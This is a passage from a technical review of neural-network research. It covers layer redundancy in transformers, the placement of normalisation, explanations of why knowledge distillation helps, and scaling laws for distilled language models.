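The same arithmetic explains why deleting layers does limited damage and why healing helps. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ both be 1. With 32 layers, the expected squared error is 1/32, or 0.031. If you delete eight layers, the other 24 supply three quarters of the correction. The shortfall contributes $0.25^2 = 0.0625$ and the remaining noise contributes $24/32^2 = 0.023$, so the error rises to 0.086. If healing scales up the 24 corrections to make up the shortfall, the error falls to 1/24, or 0.042. No single layer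 is essential in this model, but each reduces the error a little. Hinton and colleagues' ten speech networks were redundant in the same way.

To test the prediction, Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to about 200 language models from an earlier study of scaling, with separate terms for width, depth and training data. The depth term fell as $\ell^{-1.2 \pm 0.3}$, consistent with $1/\ell$. In a family of models called Pythia, each middle layer turned the running vector by an amount roughly inversely proportional to the model's depth. If deeper models added new stages of computation, their early layers should instead look like those of shallower models.

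The exponent alone can't establish that the layers are averaging. Liu and colleagues trained small students with 6 to 48 layers to copy 128-layer teachers with random weights. When each teacher layer had its own weights, the student's loss fell roughly as $1/\ell$. When all the teacher's layers shared their weights, its running vector followed a smooth path, which a student can approximate with fewer, larger steps. In that case the exponent was near 1 early in training and rose to about 3 later, so an exponent near 1 could also come from a model that hadn't finished learning a smooth path. The main evidence against smooth paths in real language models is that neighbouring layers' corrections point in largely unrelated directions.

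The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, since each layer works from the output of the layers before it. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.1, adding layers could never bring the squared error below $0.1\sigma^2$. Averaging also can't explain everything that layers do. The first and last layers change the running vector a lot in models of every depth, and the collapse of GSM8K scores looks much worse than what a slight increase in noise would cause.

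### The placement of normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. Most current language models apply it only to the input of each layer's computation, an arrangement called pre-norm:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(x_\ell))$$

The running vector itself is never rescaled, so it grows as corrections accumulate. At the start of training, all the corrections are about the same size, so later ones change the vector's direction less. Suppose each correction has length 1 and is at right angles to the running vector. After four corrections, the vector has length 2, and the next correction turns it by about 27 degrees. After 64, it has length 8, and the next correction turns it by about 7 degrees. Training could enlarge the later corrections, but as Csordás and colleagues point out, the usual penalty on large weights discourages this. *Demystifying the Roles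 of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar account by Sun and colleagues, the "curse of depth", in which growing variance makes deep layers ineffective.

The original transformer used post-norm, which rescales the running vector after each addition:

$$x_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{LN}(x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell))$$

Post-norm models rescale the running total after each layer adds its correction, which keeps later corrections from becoming relatively small. Men and colleagues trained one pre-norm and one post-norm model and found that layers' inputs and outputs were less similar in the post-norm model. But that model also broke down after about 26 billion tokens of training, which illustrates why developers gave up the design.

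In January 2026, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, presented a version that trains reliably, called KEEL. They calculated that in ordinary post-norm, the training signal shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ each time it passes back through a normalised addition. After 64 additions, it is about a four-billionth of its original strength. KEEL multiplies the running vector by a constant $\alpha$ before the addition, and also normalises the input to $F$:

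$$x_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{LN}(\alpha x_\ell + F_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(x_\ell)))$$

If $\alpha$ equals the number of additions $L$, the signal keeps a fraction $(1 + 1/L^2)^{-L/2}$ of its strength along this path, which is 99.9% for 512 additions.

Chen and Wei trained pre-norm and KEEL models on the same 250 billion tokens, then deleted one layer at a time. The first few layers were vital in both models, but deleting a shallow layer after those raised perplexity more in KEEL than in the pre-norm model. They didn't delete several layers at once or retrain the models afterwards, so it isn't clear how much of this difference would remain after retraining.

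KEEL's higher scores suggest that its harder-to-remove layers were useful. With 3 billion weights, 512 additions (256 ordinary transformer layers) and a trillion training tokens, KEEL scored 60.9% on GSM8K and the pre-norm model scored 51.0%. KEEL also had a higher learning rate, which the pre-norm model couldn't tolerate in that run. In shorter runs at a low learning rate, the two scored almost the same on GSM8K, with 30.5% for KEEL and 30.3% for the pre-norm model. At a higher rate, KEEL scored 43.8% and the pre-norm model 38.1%. Much of KEEL's benefit therefore comes from remaining stable at a higher learning rate.

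Chen and Wei found that, after the first few layers, deep layers were harder to remove than shallow ones, both in their own models and in two open models with over 70 billion weights. This conflicts with the earlier deletion studies, including that of Gromov and colleagues, who found the opposite. The tests were different, though. Chen and Wei measured perplexity immediately after deleting one layer, while Gromov and colleagues deleted blocks of layers, repaired the model with a little training and tested it mainly on exam questions. If late layers refine the next token, as Csordás and colleagues argue, deleting them would raise perplexity immediately, but a little training might easily repair the damage.

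### Task, architecture or training

The task strongly affects how much damage deleting layers does, but it doesn't seem to explain why models have spare layers. If the layers were spare because most tasks are easy, models should use them on harder tasks. Csordás and colleagues saw no sign of this, and Hu and colleagues usually saw a shift of no more than a few layers.

Architecture is a better explanation. Residual connections make it possible to delete layers, and pre-norm makes the corrections from late layers small relative to the running vector. The comparison with KEEL is the strongest evidence because both models learned from the same data. But it doesn't separate architecture from training, because moving the normalisation also changes how the training signal reaches each layer. This may matter more than any change in what the network can represent.

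Training also seems to matter when the architecture stays the same. In Pythia models, Garcia found that the gap between the replacement and interchange tests grew during training. Moumen and colleagues could remove fewer layers after fine-tuning. In its survey of earlier work, *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) reports that the pattern of similar layers in image transformers varies with architecture and size, and also with training method among networks of the same design.

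Chen and Wei also tested whether a model that was shallower from the start could do as well. They trained two pre-norm models with 3 billion weights each, one with 512 additions and the other with 128 but twice the width. Their average scores were 52.3% and 52.2%, so the extra width made up for having a quarter of the depth. The deeper model still scored higher on GSM8K, with 38.1% against 35.3%.

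## Why a teacher's outputs train a small network better than labels do

If a teacher's outputs are better to learn from than labels, a student could beat an identical network trained on labels even if the teacher had no redundant weights or layers. The improvement would then not be evidence of redundancy in the teacher. Ba and Caruana suggested several reasons why a teacher's outputs might train a student better. Later researchers have developed four main explanations, which are compatible but lead to different predictions.

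### Information about the wrong classes

Hinton and colleagues argued that a teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes show how it generalises. A good network gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. These probabilities also differ between images with the same hard label. A teacher might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse.

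To test how much a student could learn from a teacher's outputs, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the MNIST transfer set. The student made 206 errors on the test images, 133 of them on 3s. Most of these errors occurred because the student's bias for the class "3" was much too low, since 3 had never been the right answer. When they raised this bias by 3.5, the student made only 109 errors and recognised 98.6% of the 3s. They chose the value 3.5 using the test images, so the result is slightly optimistic, but the student had still learned what a 3 looks like from other digits that slightly resemble one. A student whose transfer set contained only 7s and 8s classified 86.8% of all the test digits correctly after a similar correction.

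"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" also reports training a speech network on 3% of its usual data. With labels, the network's accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then dropped sharply. With soft targets, it settled at 57.0%, close to the 58.9% reached by training on all the labels. But the soft targets came from a network trained on the full data, so they also carried information from the other 97%. The experiment shows that soft targets can convey a lot of information, but not that this information was about relations between classes.

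Those relations between classes can't be the whole explanation. Agarwal and colleagues' jet students improved a lot with only two classes, where there is no second wrong class to compare the first with. Lanzillotta and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that distillation can help even when the similarities between classes in the teacher's outputs are random.

### Labels as noisy measurements

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, start from the fact that many inputs are ambiguous. Suppose that a smudged digit is a 7 with probability 0.7, a 1 with probability 0.2 and a 9 with probability 0.1. The ideal target for a student is this list of probabilities, $p$. A hard label, $e_y$, is a single random draw from it. Its expected squared error is

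$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e_y - p\rVert^2 = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2 = 1 - (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46$$

Averaging $n$ independent labels for the same image divides this by $n$.

| Target for the smudged digit | Squared error (expected, for labels) |
|---|---|
| One hard label | 0.46 |
| Average of 10 labels | 0.046 |
| Average of 92 labels | 0.005 |
| Teacher's output of 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Teacher's output of 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.131 |

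The first teacher is slightly wrong, but its output is as accurate as the average of 92 labels for the same image. With more than 92, the average is more accurate than the teacher, because the noise in the labels keeps averaging out while the teacher's error stays the same. Most training sets have only one label per image, but a network that learns from many similar images averages over their labels in much the same way. Teachers should therefore help most when the student has little data.

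Both teachers pick the same class, so they are equally accurate on this image, but the second teacher's error is 26 times as large. By this account, a good teacher is one that gives good probabilities, which isn't the same as usually picking the right class.

Menon and colleagues prove a general version. Let $R$ be the student's true expected loss and $\tilde R$ its average loss on $N$ examples with the teacher's probabilities $p^t$ as targets. For any fixed student,

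$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R - R)^2\big] \le \frac{V}{N} + C\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p^t - p\rVert\big)^2$$

where $V$ is the variance of the loss between examples and $C$ is a constant. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, which depends on the teacher. The proof assumes that the teacher and student learn from separate samples.

In their main experiment, ResNets with 8 to 56 layers taught an 8-layer student on CIFAR-100. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, as measured by cross-entropy on the test images. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student. An earlier version of the paper, *Why distillation helps* (2020), suggests that raising the temperature works for the same reason, since large networks tend to be overconfident and a higher temperature can bring their outputs closer to the true probabilities.

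Later work supports this account. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) reports that teachers whose outputs were closer to the true probabilities produced more accurate students and less erratic training. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to teachers whose outputs are random, such as language models that write a different answer each time. In linear regression, averaging $k$ of the teacher's responses to each input divides the variance of the noise in the targets by $k$.

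*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't explain why a less noisy loss should improve accuracy. The CIFAR-100 teachers illustrate the problem, since their accuracy rose while their cross-entropy got worse. Menon and colleagues also acknowledge that their bound may be loose. If every label is certain, hard labels have no noise to remove. Few MNIST digits are ambiguous, so removing noise probably explains little of the improvement there.

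### Copying as regularisation

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, studied a student with exactly the same design as its teacher. They analysed kernel regression, which fits a smooth curve to data by combining a fixed set of patterns. A penalty discourages complicated curves. If a pattern has strength $d$ and the penalty has weight $c$, the fitted curve keeps a fraction

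$$\frac{d}{c + d}$$

of that pattern as it appears in the labels. A student that fits the teacher's curve instead of the labels shrinks each pattern a second time. The table shows the result for three patterns, with $c$ held at 1 for both fits. (In the actual analysis, $c$ changes in each round to keep the training error at a set level.) The last column shows a single fit to the labels with a heavier penalty.

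| Strength of pattern | Teacher, $c = 1$ | Student, $c = 1$ | Single fit, $c = 2.11$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 81% | 81% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.8% | 4.5% |

The heavier penalty leaves exactly as much of the strongest pattern as copying does, but over five times as much of the weakest one, so copying is not the same as increasing the penalty. If the weak patterns are mostly noise, the student will do better than its teacher, even though it received no new information about the task. The same multiplication of fractions appears in Nagarajan and colleagues' analysis of training time.

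The theory predicts that a few rounds of copying will reduce overfitting and that further rounds will do harm, because they also shrink useful patterns, eventually reducing the curve to zero. Mobahi and colleagues' experiments with deep networks were consistent with this. But the proof concerns patterns that are fixed in advance, while a deep network learns its own. The proof also requires a teacher that doesn't fit its labels exactly, since otherwise its outputs on the training examples would just be the labels.

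### Features that one network misses

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proposed that a single network tends to learn only some of the useful features in its data. For example, most photographs of cars might show both wheels and headlights. A network that learns wheels first will soon classify nearly all the photographs correctly, and its loss will be too small to make it learn headlights. It will fail on a car whose wheels are hidden. Another network with different starting weights might learn headlights and miss wheels.

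If some networks recognize cars by their wheels and others by their headlights, an ensemble of them uses both features, and its soft targets can pass both on to a student. If the headlights in one photograph look a bit like a cat's eyes, the ensemble might give "cat" a probability of 5%. A student that has learned only wheels can't reproduce this 5%, so training still pushes it to learn headlights.

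This explanation fits the results from Hinton and colleagues' ten speech networks, which differed only in their starting weights but performed clearly better together than alone. It is harder to test directly because researchers can't easily list a network's features. Allen-Zhu and Li's proof also relies on data built to have several features per class, and real data may not follow that structure as neatly.

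### The effect of dataset size

Most of these explanations had been tested on students that had as much data as their teachers. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a teacher on a full dataset, then trained pairs of identical students on fractions of it of varying size, one with the labels and the other with only the teacher's outputs. They repeated each comparison with five random seeds, using CIFAR-10 (with millions of extra synthetic images), CIFAR-100, ImageNet and, for language models, a collection of books.

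They also tried label smoothing, which spreads a little of each label's probability evenly across the classes. Ba and Caruana had found such labels much less useful than a teacher's outputs, but some researchers had still argued that distillation is just a form of label smoothing. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the teacher and students were all 18-layer ResNets.

| Share of the teacher's data | Labels | Smoothed labels | Teacher's outputs |
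|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 12.9% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 35.7% | 60.8% |
| 20% | 53.2% | 53.7% | 69.9% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 66.3% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.5% |

Label smoothing added about half a point regardless of the amount of data, while distillation added up to 25 points. Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that distillation is not a form of label smoothing. They describe the two as similar when students have all the data, but distillation still helped over four times as much in that case. The result doesn't rule out the kind of regularisation Mobahi and colleagues describe, which depends on the teacher's particular errors and doesn't spread probability evenly.

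The teacher had learned from images that the student never received, much as the teacher in the speech experiment had learned from more than the student's 3% of the data. The large gains therefore show how efficiently soft targets pass on what the teacher learned from those images, not that a student could learn that much more from the same 10% of the data without the teacher.

When Lanzillotta and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with its single most likely class, the gains shrank, especially with little data. Higher temperatures increased the gains. So the students benefited from how the teacher spread its probability across classes, and not just from its corrections to some of the labels.

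Two networks can represent the same features with different units, so one test for shared features is to compare which pairs of inputs each network represents similarly. On images, distilled students resembled their teachers, and one another, much more than label-trained students did. The distilled students kept their advantage when only the last layer was retrained on the full dataset, so the improvement was in the earlier layers. These results support the idea that students acquire features from their teachers. In language models, however, distilled students were often less similar to the teacher than label-trained ones, so the explanation may not apply to text.

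A teacher's outputs can train a student better than labels do even when the teacher is less accurate than the student. Lanzillotta and colleagues made teachers from networks pretrained on a large image collection, retraining only the last layer for each new task. On about 8,000 photographs of cars in 196 classes, the teacher scored 55.0%, a student trained on labels scored 70.2%, and a student trained on the teacher's outputs scored 73.8%. On about 76,000 photographs of food, the teacher scored 70.8%, and labels produced the better student, with 81.8% against 75.1%. This is roughly what the noise account predicts, because noise in the labels matters more than the teacher's errors when there are few examples and less when there are many. The students used training settings chosen for labels, so the comparison didn't favour distillation.

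Even when distillation needed less data than training on labels, it did not always need less computation. With two of the three teachers tried, distilling small language models took more computation than training them on labels, because the teacher had to be run too.

### Students as large as their teachers

In the last row of the CIFAR-100 table, the student had the same design and training images as its teacher, yet it scored 2.1 points higher than it did when trained on labels. The teacher had been trained on labels in the ordinary way, so the student outperformed its teacher. Furlanello and colleagues had reported the same effect in 2018, with gains of 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100.

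Redundancy can't explain these gains, because the student has the same number of weights and layers as the teacher. The student is also more accurate than the teacher, so it can't be a perfect copy, and the imperfect agreement that Stanton and colleagues measured looks less like a defect.

Three of the four explanations still apply when the student is the same size as the teacher. The teacher's outputs can be less noisy than labels, copying can filter out weak patterns, and two networks with different starting weights can learn different features. The fourth explanation, relations between classes, may also apply, but it is less obvious why a student would need the teacher's outputs to learn relations that an identical network found in the same data.

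A student that copies a teacher of its own size gains fairly little when it has all the training data. Larger teachers and ensembles can help more, presumably because their outputs are better.

### Faster learning or a better result

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that distillation makes students learn faster but doesn't change what they eventually learn. Their first model covers generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. The teacher uses all the input variables and is the best possible model of its kind. The student uses only some of the variables and learns from the teacher's outputs alone.

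In these models, the labels and the teacher's outputs have the same average relationship with every variable the student uses, so the student ends up with the same weights whichever it learns from. It still trains faster on the teacher's outputs because each target is less noisy.

We can calculate the teacher's benefit in a simple example where the label is $y = v + u + \varepsilon$. Here $v$ and $u$ are independent variables with variance 1, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with variance 3. The student receives only $v$. If it learns from labels, both $u$ and $\varepsilon$ act as noise, with a total variance of 4. If it learns from the teacher's output, $v + u$, only $u$ acts as noise, and the variance is 1. Late in training, the expected squared error in the student's weight is proportional to this variance divided by the number of steps, so learning from labels takes four times as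 many steps to reach the same error. If $\varepsilon$ were zero, the labels would equal the teacher's outputs and the teacher wouldn't help.

In their second model, a student learns a rank-1 approximation of a large matrix from a teacher that has already found the best approximation of some higher rank. As in the first model, copying the teacher leads to the same solution as training on the original matrix. Copying is faster when the matrix is large enough for the required accuracy and its spectrum meets certain conditions, because the teacher has removed many weak directions that the student would otherwise have to suppress.

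Xie and colleagues tested the prediction about noise on language models. They sorted web text by how uncertain a model was about the next token, then trained small GPT-2 models on each portion. Distillation reached the same loss in fewer steps than label training on every portion, and the difference was largest on the least predictable text. This agrees with evidence that label training catches up when there is enough data.

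But the "same final solution" result applies to simple models, whose training can't get stuck in a poor solution. For a fixed dataset, it also assumes that the teacher learned from the same examples as the student. Training a deep network can lead to many different solutions, and the gain on CIFAR-100 remained after 200 passes through the data. Slow learning also doesn't explain the result for the speech network with 3% of the data, since further training on labels made it worse. Speed is probably a large part of the benefit when data are plentiful, as in language-model pretraining, and a smaller part when the student is overfitting.

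### What the student inherits from a flawed teacher

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find a benefit that depends on the teacher being stronger. They analyse linear regression trained on each example once. The strength of the $k$-th strongest pattern in the data falls off as $k^{-\alpha}$, and a model trained on $N$ examples learns roughly the first $N^{1/\alpha}$ patterns. Both networks use features from a common set, and the student's features are a transformed version of the teacher's whose strengths fall off faster.

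For example, let $\alpha$ be 2 for the teacher and 4 for the student. From 10,000 labelled examples, the teacher learns about 100 patterns and the student about 10 (ignoring constants and logarithms). If the student then copies the teacher on unlimited new inputs, it can learn the other 90. When the patterns matter equally before this weighting, the student's remaining error falls about tenfold.

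Much of the benefit here comes from the unlimited supply of examples the teacher can label. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, the student had 500,000 inputs labelled by the teacher and only 2,000 with original labels. This explanation fits distillation with a large transfer set, such as Ba and Caruana's million extra images, but it can't explain gains when the student trained on the teacher's outputs and the one trained on labels have the same examples.

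When the student is the same size as the teacher, Wu and colleagues reach a conclusion similar to that of Mobahi and colleagues. The student copies the teacher's errors in the patterns it learns, but picks up much less of the error in patterns it hasn't learned yet. If the task depends on only a few strong patterns, stopping training at the right time keeps the student from learning most of the teacher's noise.

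However, a student can't filter out every kind of error. Random errors in the teacher's outputs can average out over many inputs. But if the teacher can't represent a feature that the student could have learned from labels, that feature is missing from every target, so copying the teacher leaves the student with a permanent error, however much data it has.

Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, isolate this problem in a model with three networks: the true function $t_0$, a teacher $t$ and a student $s$. Each has one hidden layer whose units all count equally towards the output, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. The true function depends on one extra factor that the teacher lacks. The student learns only from $t - s$, its difference from the teacher, so the strength of the missing factor has no effect on its training. The copying error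 therefore falls exactly as it would with a perfect teacher. The student's true error is higher, and the difference between the two errors is

$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\big[(t_0 - s)^2\big] - \tfrac12\mathbb{E}\big[(t - s)^2\big] = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}\big[(t_0 - t)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(t_0 - t)(t - s)\big]$$

When the student copies perfectly, $t - s$ is zero and the student's true error equals the teacher's. Making the student larger can reduce the copying error, but in Hara and Hino's calculations it hardly changed the difference between the errors. The difference grew with the strength of the missing factor and with the number of hidden units in the true function, reaching about 0.27 in the worst case they report. They used no real data or trained networks, so the 0.27 has no direct practical meaning.

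The student in this model also never receives a hard label. Hinton and colleagues' loss includes a term for the correct answer, which would restore some of the missing information. Fang and colleagues interpret that combined loss as Bayesian, with the teacher's outputs as prior knowledge that the labels update. On that view, labels should count for more as the student gets more of them, or as the teacher becomes less reliable.

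### What is left for redundancy to explain

In Hinton and colleagues' first MNIST test, training on soft targets instead of labels roughly halved the small network's errors. Better targets can account for that entire drop, so it isn't evidence of whether the teacher was too big. But the small network also came close to the accuracy of a teacher with nearly twice as many weights, which suggests that the teacher had more weights than its accuracy required, regardless of why the small network trained so well.

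Soft targets can't increase a student's capacity, so the evidence that a smaller network can do the task about as well still holds under these explanations. But they undermine the inference that the teacher's redundancy is why a student outperforms the same network trained on labels.

These explanations have different implications for whether the small network could have been trained without the large one. If the main problem is noisy labels, then more examples, or several labels for each one, should provide much of the same benefit as a teacher. If it is overfitting, better regularisation might be enough. If single networks miss features, the student may need to learn from other networks, but these could also be small. The equal-size experiments show that a teacher doesn't have to be larger than its student to be useful. On CIFAR-100, training a second copy of a network on the first one's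 outputs raised accuracy by two points.

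## How student quality scales with size, data and teacher

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) examines how the benefit of distillation changes with student size, the amount of data and teacher quality. The researchers trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at temperature 1. Each teacher had trained on a different part of the text from its students.

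### Two formulas for the loss

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. For models trained on labels, Busbridge and colleagues used

$$L = E + \left(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy on new text, $N$ is the number of weights (excluding those that turn tokens into vectors) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The two terms in the bracket account for the loss added by limited model size and limited data.

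The formula for a student also includes its teacher's loss, $L_T$:

$$L_S = L_T + L_T^{-c_0} \times m \times \left(A' N_S^{-\alpha'} + B' D_S^{-\beta'}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

The term after $L_T$ is the added loss from imperfect copying. Its last bracket falls as the student gets more weights or more tokens. The factor $L_T^{-c_0}$ rises as the teacher improves, since a better teacher is harder to copy. The middle factor, $m = (1 + r^{1/f_1})^{-c_1 f_1}$ with $r = L_T/(d_1 \tilde L_S)$, compares the teacher's loss with $\tilde L_S$, the loss the same student would reach by training on the same number of tokens with labels. This factor is near 1 for a much better teacher, about 0.11 for a teacher whose loss equals $\tilde L_S$, and close to zero for a much worse one. Improving the teacher therefore lowers the first term of the formula and raises the second, and the student gets worse if the second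 rises by more than the first falls.

Take a student with 198 million weights, 128 billion tokens and a teacher whose loss is 2.2. With the coefficients that Busbridge and colleagues report, training on labels would give

$$\tilde L_S = 1.220 + \left(\frac{3355}{N^{0.408}} + \frac{18186}{D^{0.431}}\right)^{0.452} = 1.220 + (1.382 + 0.297)^{0.452} = 2.48$$

For the distilled student, the three factors in the copying cost are 0.134, 0.561 and 3.353, so

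$$L_S = 2.2 + 0.134 \times 0.561 \times 3.353 = 2.45$$

The table repeats the calculation for other teachers and amounts of data. The teacher sizes assume 20 training tokens per weight.

| What the student learns from | 4 billion tokens | 128 billion tokens | 512 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 2.79 | 2.48 | 2.44 |
| Teacher with loss 2.5 (about 0.6 billion weights) | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.52 |
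| Teacher with loss 2.2 (about 2.4 billion weights) | 2.58 | 2.45 | 2.42 |
| Teacher with loss 2.0 (about 7.8 billion weights) | 2.54 | 2.47 | 2.45 |

With 4 billion training tokens, students trained by any of the teachers beat those trained on labels, and the best teacher produces the best student. With 128 billion, the middle teacher does best and the weakest does worse than labels. With 512 billion, labels also beat the strongest teacher. The formula's predictions can be off by about 1%, or 0.025 here, so the smallest differences in the table mean little by themselves. But Busbridge and colleagues saw the same pattern in their training runs, where improving the teacher eventually made some students worse.

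One clear flaw in the formula is that it never predicts that a student will beat its teacher, because the term it adds to the teacher's loss for imperfect copying can't be negative. Some students in the experiments did beat their teachers. These students were larger than their teachers, and with enough further training their loss rose back towards the teacher's.

### Better teachers, worse students

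Researchers first studied this effect, which they call the capacity gap, in image networks. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, trained an 18-layer ResNet to classify ImageNet photographs with several teachers. For the results in the last column, the student stopped copying partway through training and finished on labels alone.

| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's error, copying stopped early |
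|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.24% | – |
| 18 layers | 30.24% | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| 34 layers | 26.70% | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| 50 layers | 23.85% | 30.95% | 29.35% |

Cho and Hariharan trained students with three different teachers, and each student did worse than one trained on labels alone. They think the student was too small to match both the teacher and the labels, so late in training it fit the teacher better and the labels worse. When they stopped the copying early, all three teachers helped, but the larger ones still produced slightly worse students.

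In another experiment, a 50-layer teacher stopped training after 35 passes through the data. Its error was 27.01%, over three points worse than with full training, but its student's error fell from 29.35% to 29.05%.

Cho and Hariharan attribute the whole effect to the student's limited capacity. On CIFAR-10, one small student disagreed with its smallest teacher on 6.3% of test images and with its largest on 7.0%, but it disagreed with both equally often on the training images (1.7%). If the student lacked the capacity to imitate the larger teacher, it should have disagreed with that teacher more often on the training images too. For this student, at least, the problem seems to be that its imitation of the larger teacher carried over less well to new images.

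*Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2019) proposed distilling the teacher into a medium-sized assistant network, then distilling the assistant into the student. On CIFAR-10, a student with two convolutional layers reached 70.2% accuracy when trained on labels, 72.6% when distilled from a ten-layer teacher, and 73.5% with a four-layer assistant in between. On ImageNet, an assistant raised a small ResNet's accuracy from 66.6% to 67.4%. The best assistants were roughly halfway between student and teacher in accuracy, not in number of layers.

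Cho and Hariharan had tried the same idea without success. Their small network had an average error of 8.03% when it copied the large teacher directly and 7.99% when it copied a medium network that had copied the large one. Its error was lower, 7.68%, when it copied a medium network trained only on labels. Differences in method may explain the disagreement. Cho and Hariharan kept the same settings throughout and averaged five runs, while Mirzadeh and colleagues tried 120 combinations of settings for each result and reported the best test accuracy. Reporting the best result could account for some of their smaller gains, which were 0.3 to 0.4 points for ResNets on the two CIFAR datasets.

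Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that large teachers are harder to copy partly because they are more certain, which makes their soft targets more like hard labels. Raising the temperature softens the targets, but when Cho and Hariharan raised it to 20 on ImageNet, the larger teachers still produced worse students. *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (2026) reports a much larger gap between the students of small and large teachers when training with only 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images. With the best temperature for each, a narrow teacher's student scored 63.7%, while the student of a teacher eight times as wide scored 47.3%.

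Busbridge and colleagues describe the gap as a difference in learning ability, which depends on training data as well as size. In a small synthetic task, they made a student worse just by training a teacher of the same size on more data. They also proved that the gap occurs in a simple model where each network is a weighted sum of patterns and the sum of its squared coefficients is limited.

For example, suppose that the true function contains 16 patterns, each with coefficient 1, and that both networks have a limit of 2. A teacher that has learned four patterns can give each its full coefficient, since $\sqrt{4} = 2$, and its squared error is 12 because it misses the other 12 patterns. A teacher that has learned all 16 has to reduce each coefficient to 0.5 to stay within the limit, which gives a squared error of only $16 \times 0.25 = 4$. But a student that can learn only the first four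 patterns has an error of 12 with the first teacher and 13 with the second, because the second teacher halved those four coefficients to make room for patterns that the student can't learn.

### Is the teacher's loss all that matters?

Busbridge and colleagues compared teachers trained with the same amount of computation, some with more weights and others with more data, to separate the effect of a teacher's size from that of its training. Once they knew the teacher's loss, also knowing its size and training data did not help them predict the student's loss. Their formula therefore describes the teacher only by its loss, $L_T$.

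In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion weights on 10 to 300 billion tokens, and used each to teach a student with 1.7 billion weights. When the teacher's outputs counted heavily in training, the teacher's loss alone predicted how much the student improved on new text from the same source as the training data. It did not predict improvement on 11 other collections of text, where smaller teachers could produce better students than larger teachers with lower loss.

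They also found a capacity gap. With a teacher of 8 billion weights, the student's perplexity on the other collections improved by 8.9% when the teacher had trained on 100 billion tokens, but by only 7.2% when it had trained on 300 billion. With a teacher the same size as the student, also trained on 300 billion tokens, it improved by 7.6%. A weaker teacher, with 0.7 billion weights and trained on 50 billion tokens, still improved the student's perplexity on the other collections by 1.6%, though it made perplexity on the original kind of text slightly worse.

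Lu and Liu also report gains on 15 question-answering tests, but these are noisier. Two of their models with 3.8 billion weights, which differed only in their random seed, averaged 42.9% and 42.2%, a relative difference of 1.7%. The reported improvement was 4.3% with the same-size teacher and 2.8% with the 8-billion-weight teacher, a gap no larger than the difference between seeds. Lu and Liu also picked the best of six mixtures of labels and teacher outputs for each result, which slightly exaggerates the gains.

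The weight given to the teacher's outputs in training may itself matter. Lu and Liu generally got worse students when they trained them on those outputs alone, but Busbridge and colleagues found that the student's loss barely changed as long as the teacher's outputs had more than half the weight.

Both studies used existing text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for it, so the training text changes as the student improves. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) fits similar formulas to this method. Formulas that included the teacher's test score as well as the sizes of the two networks had about half the error of formulas based on size alone, so here too the teacher's size isn't enough to predict how well it will teach.

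### When labels catch up

Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation can't produce a lower loss than training on labels when both have enough data or computation. With the best possible teacher, the two methods eventually reach the same loss, and with any other teacher, training on labels eventually gives a lower one. For the student with 198 million weights, their coefficients give a loss of 2.38 with unlimited tokens, whether it learns from labels or from the best teacher. The computation needed for training on labels to match distillation grows with the student's size.

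If someone has to train a teacher just to produce one student, training the student on labels with the same total computation works at least as well. Distillation saves computation when the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as teaching several students, but only up to the point where training on labels works equally well.

This is the best evidence so far against the claim that small networks can learn certain functions only through a teacher. If the same network can reach the same loss when trained on labels, then the teacher speeds up learning, as Xie and colleagues' simple models predict, without enabling the network to learn anything it couldn't learn from labels.

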